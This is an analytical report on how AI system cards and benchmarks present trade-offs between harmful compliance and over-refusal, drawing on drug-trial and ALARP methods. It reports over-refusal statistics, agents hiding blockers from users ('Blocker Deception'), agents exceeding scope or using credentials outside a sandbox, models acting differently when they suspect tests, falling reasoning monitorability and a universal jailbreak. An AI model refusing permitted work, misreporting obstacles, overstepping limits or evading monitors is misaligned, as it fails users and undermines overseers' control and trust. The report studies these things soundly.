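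Changing the outcomes after seeing the results is worse. If a treatment has no effect on any of 17 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% test is

1 − 0.95¹⁷ ≈ 58%.

A researcher who can choose the main outcome after seeing the results will often find a favorable one to report. CONSORT asks authors to define outcomes beforehand, explain any changes, and say where to find data on outcomes omitted from the report.

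A rule for leaving out minor results can do similar damage. Some researchers report only the harms that affected at least 5% of participants. That rule would remove every row of the albiglutide table except renal impairment. Junqueira and colleagues recommend against such cut-offs, which researchers often pick after the trial. They suggest summarizing the harms in the main report and listing all of them in a supplement. The same format would suit a system card with dozens of tests.

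### As low as reasonably practicable

Safety engineers often start from a different question, which is whether they could reasonably do more to reduce a risk. The principle is known as ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021), the Malaysian edition of the international standard IEC 31010, divides risks into three zones:

- An intolerable risk cannot be justified except in extraordinary circumstances.
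- A broadly acceptable risk is so low that nobody need consider reducing it further.
- Between the two, the organisation should reduce the risk if this is reasonably practicable.

The limits for British nuclear plants, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, mark the edges of the middle zone.

The term "reasonably practicable" comes from British law. In a 1949 case about a mine road, the Court of Appeal held that an owner may reject a precaution only if the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to prevent five bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people would not.

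This differs from an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, in which a company may refuse any measure that costs more than it is worth. Under ALARP, it must adopt the measure unless

cost ÷ benefit > proportion factor,

where the factor is more than 1 and rises with the risk. The HSE has no formula for the factor, so companies have to argue each case. If several options pass the test, the company must take the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper.

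When one request in 100 is harmful, moving from setting B to setting A loses 462 harmless tasks for each harmful answer avoided. On an ordinary comparison, someone who considers a harmful answer as bad as 100 lost tasks would keep B, because the loss is 4.6 times the benefit. Under ALARP, the developer would have to switch to A unless 4.6 times counts as grossly disproportionate. ALARP therefore favours safety, but applying it requires a proportion factor as well as an exchange rate, and people could dispute both.

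Another difficulty is that the HSE counts the sacrifice to the company, including lost productivity, whereas the burden of over-refusal falls mostly on users. A strict reading could therefore ignore much of that burden and push developers towards refusing too often. The HSE's rules on transferred risk would only partly correct this. If a precaution creates a new hazard for somebody else, the company must control that hazard too, and must drop the precaution if the new risk is greater than the one it prevents. These rules might protect a nurse who cannot get an answer about a lethal dose, but not a programmer who only loses an afternoon.

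ALARP is also harder to apply to new technology. Inspectors settle most cases by comparing a company's precautions with recognised good practice, and frontier AI has little of it. The HSE adds that a practice may be universal in an industry and still not be good enough. Standards Malaysia notes that the risks of a new technology, and the ways to reduce them, may be poorly understood. The British guidance is under revision, but the HSE (2025) does not intend to change the principles behind its three zones.

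Without agreed limits, a developer cannot show which zone its model is in, but it can still accept the burden of proof. For each safeguard it rejected, a report could give the expected reduction in harm, the downsides for users and the reason for rejecting it. This would give readers more information than a statement that the remaining risk is low.

### Globally at least equivalent

Under the principle "globally at least equivalent", an organisation can offset a rise in one risk with a fall in others. Standards Malaysia allows this only if the organisation demonstrates that the fall is at least as large as the rise. The principle doesn't allow more usefulness to offset more harm, so a model that carried out more malicious requests and also completed more legitimate tasks would fail the test.

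Sonnet 5 shows what a demonstration would involve. Compared with Sonnet 4.6, it carried out 15.77 percentage points fewer malicious requests in Claude Code, but gave harmful answers to 1.06 points more of the general requests on the bare API. If every harmful answer were equally bad, the total would fall only if there were fewer than

15.77 ÷ 1.06 ≈ 15

harmful general requests for each malicious coding request. Anthropic would need to know its traffic to make that claim. It would also have to decide how advice on drug doses compares with malware, and the victims of one are not the victims of the other. The principle works best for risks of the same kind, such as deaths from two causes on one railway. For anything else it requires weights, which, according to the standard, an organisation should decide, account for and share.

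### An effects table for an AI model

The effects table seems the easiest of these methods to borrow, because it requires neither a limit nor a common unit. But a drug trial has a defined group of patients, a control group and a period of follow-up, and all three are harder to supply for a general-purpose model.

A medicine is approved for a particular use, but a chatbot may both write software and answer medical questions, which carry different benefits and harms. A single table of benefits and harms for all uses would be either vague or hundreds of rows long, so a developer would do better to publish one for each major use.

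AI reports usually compare a new model with the previous one. Where the data exist, adding a second control column for people working without AI or with other tools would help reveal a gradual rise in total risk.

Follow-up is the weakest point. Junqueira and colleagues describe a blood disorder caused by the drug heparin that appears 5 to 14 days after treatment begins. One trial looked for it only in the first five days after surgery, so a later review excluded the trial. Most tests of AI models are shorter still. Ziosi and colleagues cite the death by suicide of a 16-year-old in April 2025, after months of separate conversations in which ChatGPT had given harmful advice. A test made up of single prompts could miss harm that builds up over many conversations.

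The table below compares a hypothetical coding agent with its predecessor. It includes a column for the people affected, which the EMA's table lacks because a patient usually receives both the benefit and the harm of a medicine.

| Effect (all figures invented) | Who is affected | Unit | New model | Old model | Uncertainty and strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Favourable** | | | | | |
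| Ordinary coding tasks completed | Customers | % of 1,000 tasks | 81 | 72 | +9 points (±3.7); tasks taken from real projects |
| Malicious requests carried out | Targets of attacks | % of 400 requests | 6 | 14 | −8 points (±4.1); no persistent attackers in the test |
| **Unfavourable** | | | | | |
| Permitted security tasks refused | Security staff | % of 400 requests | 9 | 4 | +5 points (±3.4); requests chosen because they look dangerous |
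| Files deleted without permission | Customers and their clients | Cases in 10,000 sessions | 3 | 1 | Too few cases to tell the models apart |
| Real attacks that used the model | The public | Attacks per year | Not known | Not known | Nobody can trace most attacks to a model |

The table shows that most customers gain, possible victims of attacks probably gain, and security staff lose. The result for malicious requests comes from a test, and the number of real attacks is unknown. A developer that reported only what it had measured would leave out the last row. Below the table, the developer could add its conclusions and reasons in the FDA's style, for example that it will release the model to everyone but give vetted security firms a version that refuses less.

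The main weakness is that somebody has to choose the rows. For medicines, the EMA's assessors decide which effects matter, and they do not sell the drug. An AI developer would choose the rows for its own product, so it should publish the list before testing begins and report every row, even those where the result is zero or unknown.

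## What do AI developers and independent testers publish now?

System cards already contain many of the figures that an effects table for an AI model would need, and some now show results for harmful and harmless requests on one chart. But a buyer usually still can't work out how much capability a model lost in exchange for a gain in safety, because developers often measure the two in different settings, compare them with different older models, or change the tests between releases.

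### OpenAI's charts and settings

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a "Safety Pareto chart" that plots how often a model handles harmful requests safely against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on both measures, which is the right kind of evidence for a claim of Pareto improvement.

The chart describes only part of the product, however. OpenAI ran its safety evaluations without system-level safeguards, such as the deployed product's filters, which can also block harmless requests. The company also trained Astra so that it can apply a stricter refusal policy to users flagged as potentially high-risk. A security researcher flagged by mistake might therefore get more refusals than the chart suggests.

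OpenAI's card for Astra reports at least one regression prominently. One of the seven safety points at the start is that the model's "monitorability" has fallen, so people who read its written reasoning to catch misbehaviour are more likely to miss it.

OpenAI reports in *GPT-5.6* (2026) that it ran safety tests on an August update to ChatGPT at the lowest reasoning effort it offers, because most use happens there, and capability assessments at the highest, to find the upper limit of the model's skills. Each choice is sensible, but readers can't see any trade-off when the two results come from different settings. Suppose that a model assists with 4% of harmful requests and completes 60% of tasks at low effort, and that these figures rise to 8% and 85% at high effort. A report that followed OpenAI's rule would print 4% and 85%, even though no user can get both at the same setting.

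The August card does give figures for regressions. The table converts some of its safety scores into the percentage of unsafe replies.

| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | OpenAI's reading of the change since June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, long simulated conversations | 18.4% | 3.3% | 9.9% | Significant regression |
| Sexual content | 11.2% | 3.0% | 8.6% | Not comparable |
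| Gore | 18.8% | 17.3% | 23.5% | Not comparable |
| Extremism | 5.7% | 5.7% | 9.4% | No significant difference |
| Non-violent crime | 6.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% | No significant difference |

OpenAI compared the new model with the June update, the version it replaced. If the company had compared it with GPT-5.3 Instant instead, it could have presented the self-harm and sexual-content results as improvements. OpenAI also said that the rise in unsafe replies about self-harm did not appear in its experiments with real users, and that a separate safeguard limits sexual content.

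The finding of "no significant difference" offers limited reassurance because the extremism test appears to be small. The scores for six models take only three values, spaced as they would be if the test had 53 prompts. In that case, the rise from 5.7% to 9.4% is two extra unsafe replies, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and the test could not have detected a doubling of the rate. Any reply that breaks no policy also gets full marks on these tests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

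### The case of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI has publicly described one trade-off. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a tension between keeping an agent within scope and stopping it from giving up when it hits an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to giving up than earlier models. Jain's statement included no rates for either problem, so outsiders could not judge the size of the trade-off.

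GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, though, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this problem on a page headed "Blocker Deception".

The two changes may be connected. An agent that no longer bypasses locked folders will leave more tasks unfinished, and so have more obstacles to report. But OpenAI measured the two behaviours in different tests, and the models differ in more than one way, so the results don't establish that one change caused the other. A better test would give both models the same blocked tasks and count how often each one broke the rules, stopped and said so, stopped without saying so, or found a legitimate way through.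 Customers could then see whether the newer model breaks the rules less often but stops without saying so more often.

OpenAI also says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, greatly reduce the omissions. A company that builds its own agent on the model would have to write and test similar instructions itself.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter review by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing jailbreak resistance get worse. The version for everyday chat, released about a week later, resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor but refuses slightly more legitimate requests in difficult tests, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. This looks like the familiar trade-off between resisting jailbreaks and answering legitimate requests, although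 comparing two releases cannot prove it.

The launch post mostly advertises capability and cost. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run. A buyer choosing an agent for such work would also need to know how often the model hid an obstacle during the same exam.

### Anthropic's mixed results and Google's relative ones

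Anthropic tends to summarise harmful compliance and over-refusal close together. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called the safety results mixed compared with Mythos 5. The model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Presenting these results together lets readers see that keeping over-refusal low may have increased harmful compliance.

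For the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal and some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It said that changes to the claude.ai system prompt had largely fixed the regressions. Like OpenAI's instructions for Codex, these changes apply to only one product. A counselling service that uses either model through the API with its own system prompt cannot assume it has the same protection.

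Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports results for safety, tone and unjustified refusals as changes from Gemini 3.0 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* does the same relative to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Listing the three measures together helps readers see when one improves and another worsens.

A change in the rate of unjustified refusals is hard to interpret without the rate itself. A rise of one percentage point could be from 1% to 2%, which doubles the problem, or from 20% to 21%, which few users would notice. Google describes unjustified refusals as "low" for both models but lists only differences, so a buyer cannot check that description. Adding a column with the actual rates would solve this.

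### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 allow an unusually clean comparison because they are the same underlying model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi notes that they differ only in their safeguards, which are more permissive for Mythos, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. If Anthropic ran both on the same harmful and harmless requests, any difference beyond random variation would come from the safeguards. The results would show how much the safeguards reduce harmful responses and how much they interfere with harmless requests.

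The published figures show part of the performance lost to safeguards. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it published their scores on 15 benchmarks. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that asterisks marked the tests on which Fable scored slightly lower because the safeguards had routed some questions to Opus 4.8.

Averages make this cost look small. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Fable 5 scored 80.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. If the filters handed over a random 5% of such tasks, the loss would be about

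0.05 × (80.3 − 69.2) ≈ 0.6 percentage points.

A customer whose tasks all triggered the filters would lose the full 11 points. Most users lose almost nothing, but a few specialists lose most of what they paid for, so reports should list the loss separately for biologists, security staff and everyone else.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by thezvi, estimates that the filters fired on roughly 5% of ordinary queries, which is the figure used in this calculation. The review argues that the handovers to Opus are a minor drawback, because Mythos was never available to the public and the practical alternative to Fable was Opus for every question. That argument is fair for a typical user but less convincing for a biologist whose questions nearly all go to Opus, since Fable is also slower and more expensive.

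For version 5.2, Help Net Security reports that blocks fell by about 55% overall, with falls of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If these were the only two categories, cybersecurity accounted for about three-quarters of blocks under Fable 5.1 and accounts for two-thirds now. The figures still don't include the share of all requests that were blocked. A 55% fall would leave 2.25% of requests blocked if the starting rate was 5%, but about 0.2% if it was 0.5%.

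The benefit of the safeguards is harder to find. Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations for the 5.1 generation on Mythos. When it launched the first pair, it measured misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model is the same. This inference is reasonable for the model's own tendencies, but it cannot show how many harmful answers the filters stop. To show that, Anthropic would have to publish how often each product complies with the same harmful requests.

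Refusal counts may miss some losses in capability. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, highlights a passage in the Fable 5 card where Anthropic said it had added measures that limit Claude's effectiveness on requests to help develop frontier language models. As the title suggests, a user who gets a worse answer without being told cannot report it as a refusal. Detecting the loss would require comparing answer quality with the measures on and off.

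### Testing before and after safeguards

In a paper from March 2025, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argued that developers should test every model twice. The first test uses a version that refuses nothing, to find out what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. The second uses the version on sale, to find out how well the safeguards work. The researchers then looked at what companies had disclosed about dangerous capabilities:

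| Developer and models | Tested before safeguards? | Tested after safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, on a loosely defined "low-refusal" version | No |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, but without refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen-2 | No | Briefly |
| DeepSeek, V3 | No | No |

Either test alone can mislead. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still have dangerous knowledge, which a new jailbreak or a theft of its weights could expose. Such a model needs strong security, and its developer should not release it for download. A model that answers dangerous requests may know too little to help anyone. It may be harmless now, but it needs better safeguards before its developer makes it more capable.

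Bowen and colleagues compared models' chemistry knowledge with how often they complied with unsafe chemistry requests. They estimated knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice questions, which the models almost never refused. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a filter judged unsafe. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on the multiple-choice questions, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests and o1 with 10–15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but had lower scores, about 55% and 45%.

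If the highest acceptable accuracy were 60%, o1 might be suitable to sell with its current safeguards, GPT-4o would need better safeguards, and the other two might be safe even as open-weight models. If the limit were 80%, all four might be suitable for release. The samples are too small for finer distinctions. For example, five answers out of 39 give a rate of 13%, with an interval from about 6% to 27%.

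Bowen and colleagues argue that evaluations should guide future precautions as well as show whether the current model is safe, and that a developer needs to know whether its safeguards work before it trains a model that depends on them. They are answering the objection that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, either that the model lacks dangerous skills or that it reliably refuses to use them. They accept that creating a version without refusals carries a security risk.

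The proposal covers only half of the trade-off because all its test requests are dangerous. To show a safeguard's trade-off, a report needs to include how often the model assists with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, both before and after the safeguard is added.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) supports the case for testing in layers. The biosecurity organisation tested several variants of the same checkpoint (a saved version of the model) with different safeguards. With the outer biological filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied a new variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused them all throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed both the weakness and the fix.

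Outside testers don't always get to check the final version of a model. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said its launch configuration blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks it had verified, but the institute could not run the tests needed to confirm this, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A report should identify the exact configuration behind each outside test result, because the released version may be stricter and may also refuse harmless requests more often.

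Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and OpenAI reported more signs of such suspicion in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves more cautiously when it suspects a test, its harmful compliance rate in ordinary use could be higher than the published rate, and its over-refusal rate could be lower.

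### What outside testers measure

Independent testers can give the same prompts to every company's models. Scale Labs' *Fortress*, the leaderboard for the FORTRESS benchmark, pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic. For example, one prompt might ask for a plan to repeat a crime, and its partner for a history of that crime. A panel of three models checks each answer to an adversarial prompt against four to seven yes-or-no questions written by experts. Another model counts refusals of the harmless prompts.

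Scale ranks models by risk and puts over-refusal in brackets. In its table of 26 models, most of them now old, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 share first place. These are six of the results, with lower scores better in both columns:

| Model | Risk score | Harmless prompts refused | On the frontier of the 26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07% | Yes |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42% | Yes |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89% | Yes |
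| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16% | No, nine models dominate it |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 61.68 | 1.58% | No, four models dominate it |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49% | Yes |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 share first place, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts. Eight of the 26 models are on the frontier, so a buyer could rule out the other 18 on these scores without deciding how much weight to give each measure. The ranking by risk does not show which models are on the frontier. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku is in the upper half of the table, even though every model above it except Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores better on both measures.

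The two columns also use different units. The over-refusal score is a share of requests, but the risk score is the average share of the experts' questions that the judges answered "yes". A risk score of 25 could mean that a model fully answered a quarter of the dangerous prompts or that it gave a quarter of the dangerous details in reply to every prompt. To compare the number of harmful answers with the number of blocked requests, readers would need to know how many answers exceeded some level of harm, so it would help if Scale published the distribution of risk scores across answers.

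Another Scale study looked only at refusals. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes 2,390 real exchanges from a US student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, and 12.2% met with an outright refusal. The rate depended heavily on the task:

| Defensive task | Refused |
|---|---|
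| System hardening (making systems more difficult to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

A team that split its requests equally between hardening and log analysis could expect refusals about 22% of the time, almost twice the average. Requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused. Saying that the work was authorised seemed to make refusal more likely, which is a problem for any developer that expects honest users to explain themselves. When the researchers removed such statements from refused prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

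Campbell's study shows that a single over-refusal rate can hide a serious problem for a particular group of users. Campbell also concludes that safety training puts defenders at a disadvantage because attackers face no equivalent constraint. The study cannot establish this because it included no attackers, and models refused many malicious prompts in FORTRESS. Campbell recommends measuring harmful compliance and refusals of defensive work together, which would show how many attacks the refusals prevented.

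The security company Gray Swan launched a tracker in December 2026 that reports each hazard separately, unlike a composite such as the Artificial Analysis Safety Index. A buyer would still want to see how many ordinary tasks each model completed under the same conditions, because an agent can avoid most hazards by doing very little.

### How a trade-off can disappear from a report

A developer can hide a trade-off, often unintentionally, even when every number it publishes is accurate. The simplest way is to report capability and safety results in different places. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it announced that the model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran that test without production safeguards. The jailbreak resistance results are in the system card, and the chart of unnecessary refusals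 is in another chapter of the card. A security firm could read all three and still not know how much of its permitted work the finished product would do.

Safety and capability results can also have different baselines. In the August card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI compared safety results with those of the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, but health results with those of a version labelled only "GPT-5.5 Instant". On HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical uses, the score rose from 38.4 to 54.0. The June update may already have included some of that gain, so readers can't weigh it against the worse results on self-harm, which are measured from that update.

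Anthropic handled a similar choice better when it tested whether models would use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment). Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, far below the 21% for Mythos 5.1 and about the same as the 3.3% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic published all three figures, so readers could choose the comparison that matched their decision.

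The choice of prompts can also favour the new model. OpenAI built its main safety benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and it had attacker models write jailbreaks designed to beat past GPT models. Suppose two models are equally safe, and each consistently fails on its own random 10% of prompts. A test containing only the old model's failures would score the old model at 0% and the new one at about 90%. OpenAI acknowledges that low scores for its older models on the jailbreak test are expected. Half of the attacks came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in training. This helps show that Astra didn't merely memorise the attacks, but it doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage. A fair comparison needs some prompts that the tester chose without looking at any model's answers.

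Developers also drop metrics, sometimes for good reasons. OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file are meant to hijack an agent, because recent models had saturated them. In its August results, every listed model scored at least 99.8% on one of the two tests. On its newer prompt injection test, Astra raised the defence success rate from 96.23% to 99.79%, so that test may soon be saturated too. A saturated safety test can still reveal a sudden relapse, so developers could keep running the old tests and report them in a single line unless a score falls.

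Changes to a test are harder to follow. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores from different system cards. After publishing the Astra card, it corrected the model's HealthBench scores because of a misconfiguration and updated some of its alignment tests. It recorded both changes in a dated log and ran Astra on the updated tests, so readers have the same model's results on the old and new versions. Without both sets of results, readers could not tell whether a change in score came from the model or the test.

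A developer may publish a safety report after customers have begun using the model, or include too little detail to check. In 2025, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking a public commitment by delaying its safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that they also objected that the model card was "minimal" and lacked substantive detail on external evaluations. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK institute, had examined the model.

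## What do guidance, standards and law ask a report to contain?

Government institutes, researchers and AI companies have written recommendations for reporting tests, and the EU, California and New York have added rules. Nearly all of these improve the reporting of single metrics, and only a few passages would help a reader see how much usefulness a model lost in exchange for a gain in safety. A developer could follow most of the guidance and still test a model's skills with its safeguards off, test its refusals with them on, and publish both results.

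### Guidance from government institutes

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, AI 800-2, for comment until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a set of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results.

According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST's draft advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty, share details and data, and qualify their claims. It also advises them to consider publishing the result for each test item as well as the total. Item-level results would let readers make paired comparisons between two settings. The draft concentrates on capability, but NIST notes that many of the practices also suit other properties, such as robustness.

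The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further. They tested 14 models as agents in more than 500 benchmark runs and measured consistency, robustness, predictability and safety as well as accuracy. To measure safety, they had a language model read the full record of each run and grade any rule violations by severity. On a customer-service benchmark, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which would not have been visible from accuracy scores alone. This method suits a trade-off report because the success rate and the violation rate come from the same runs.

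*Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has a narrower scope. The EU and nine countries, including the US and the UK, produced it jointly. It covers automated tests of capability but not refusal testing, tests of how a model tends to behave, or the interpretation of results, so it doesn't cover the harmful compliance rate, the over-refusal rate or any comparison between them.

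Following some of the network's advice could hide a trade-off. An evaluator looking for the upper limit of a model's skill may rewrite the prompts between runs to reduce refusals. This is sensible, since a refusal reveals little about skill, but the final score then describes a model that refuses less often than it would with ordinary prompts. The network does tell evaluators to record each change and its effect on the results. If refusals fell from 12% of tasks to 1%, publishing that record would let readers see the drop, which the final score alone would not show.

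In a broader post, Canada's innovation department (ISED) recommends that every evaluator disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. It also asks for the formula or code for each measure and the evaluator's reason for choosing it. The post doesn't discuss composite scores, but a composite's formula includes its weights, so an evaluator who followed this advice would have to publish the weights.

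ISED also recommends stating the context of use, for example whether a test represents an ordinary user who asks once or an attacker who rewords a request hundreds of times. A developer could follow this recommendation by labelling a capability result "ordinary user" and a safety result "determined attacker", but readers still wouldn't have both results for the same kind of user.

NIST's "measurement trees" keep the parts of a combined score visible. NIST (2025) used them to combine different kinds of evidence in a pilot of its ARIA programme, which assesses the risks and impacts of AI. Evaluators can zoom in on parts of the tree, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. A reader who disliked the overall score could find the branch responsible. But a tree still needs published weights, like any other composite score.

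Other NIST work either refines single measurements or leaves the goals to the user. AI 800-3 offers statistical models that, according to NIST, often quantify the uncertainty in a benchmark score more precisely. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a draft method for building tests around an organisation's own objectives. The draft describes testing as evidence that a system can meet goals "while minimizing negative impacts", which covers both sides of a trade-off but not how to weigh them. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a further draft about evaluating uplift, which is the help a model gives beyond what the user already knows.

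DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI developed with NIST's AI centre, comes closer to showing a trade-off. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models for accuracy and willingness to answer. The researchers expected models to answer more often when the benefit was high and the risk low, but found no such pattern. Moderate rates of over-refusal and harmful compliance could hide this failure, because neither rate shows whether a model refuses the right questions.

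### A standard for dangerous capabilities

The most detailed reporting standard covers one kind of test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what developers should publish about benchmarks of chemical and biological skills that could help someone make a weapon. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Their checklist has 28 items in six groups:

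- Threat relevance: the danger the test concerns, the scores that would rule it in or out, and a sample question with an answer.
- Test construction: the number and type of questions, how grading works and how well the graders agree.
- Elicitation: the exact model version, the safeguards in force and the methods used to draw out the model's best performance.
- Performance: typical or maximum scores, uncertainty, the number of runs and results under other conditions.
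- Baseline: human scores or another point of comparison.
- Interpretation: the overall conclusion, what would disprove it, predictions for the near future, the time allowed for interpreting results before release and any notable disagreements.

The item on safeguards would show when a capability score and a refusal score came from different settings. The item on other conditions could show how much the filters reduce dangerous help, if the developer ran the test with and without them. A developer that states in advance which score would confirm a danger also comes close to setting a threshold. But no item on the list concerns harmless requests, so a developer could satisfy all 28 items with a filter that refused every harmless biology question.

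*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025, and all three came out before the standard. Some of the 28 items are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so the comparison counted 23. Eight of these were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and the remaining seven were met by none.

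No report gave a sample question, full details of how the testers drew out the model's best performance, or concrete conditions that would disprove its conclusions. Claude 4's report, for example, included a private test of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions", but readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan, which matters a great deal for the risk.

Small omissions could change how large a risk appears. OpenAI gave o3 a multiple-choice version of a virology test with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1. When the test's creators later required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone weighing o3's added usefulness against its added risk would have seen no increase in risk from the first version, but a score nine points higher on the second.

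Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, so readers could not tell from its comparison how the model performed against human experts. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and roughly the same on the other three, although the human score on one test came from a harder version.

The researchers acknowledge that judging whether a report meets an item is partly subjective. Usually two of them scored each test independently, then all three settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. The checklist also measures only the quality of reporting, so a developer could get full marks for thoroughly describing a poor test.

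### Both kinds of error

Anthropic's recent advice is the clearest on measuring both sides of the trade-off. The company's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) says that a safety evaluation should test whether the model "did the right thing" with a given input. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports that Anthropic recommends measuring both willingness to comply with harmful requests and rejection of harmless ones. A model that refused every question about suicide could score well on a refusal test but would fail a person in crisis.

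In that example, the distinction between safety and capability metrics is also unclear, because refusing to talk to someone at risk of suicide may itself cause harm. Including such refusals under both would count them twice, so the developer should state in the report where it counted them.

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* gives more detailed advice to researchers applying for a $5 million grant programme. It lists measuring only one of the two errors as a common flaw. It also recommends giving results by severity, scoring separate aspects of an answer separately and testing the product the claim is about, rather than, for example, testing the API to measure risks in a consumer chatbot. A report that followed this advice for both kinds of request would give two error rates for the same product and separate serious failures from minor ones.

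The guidance also suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex evaluations with several turns, and at least 1,000 for simpler ones with a single turn. These sizes are only a rough guide for other kinds of test, but they show how much data is needed to measure a trade-off. Anthropic used 61 requests to measure a rise of 5.8 percentage points in Sonnet 5's failures on permitted requests in Claude Code. With 100 requests, the margin of error would be about 6.3 points in the worst case, where each request always gives the same outcome, so the rise would still be in doubt. With 1,000 requests, the margin would be about 2.0 points.

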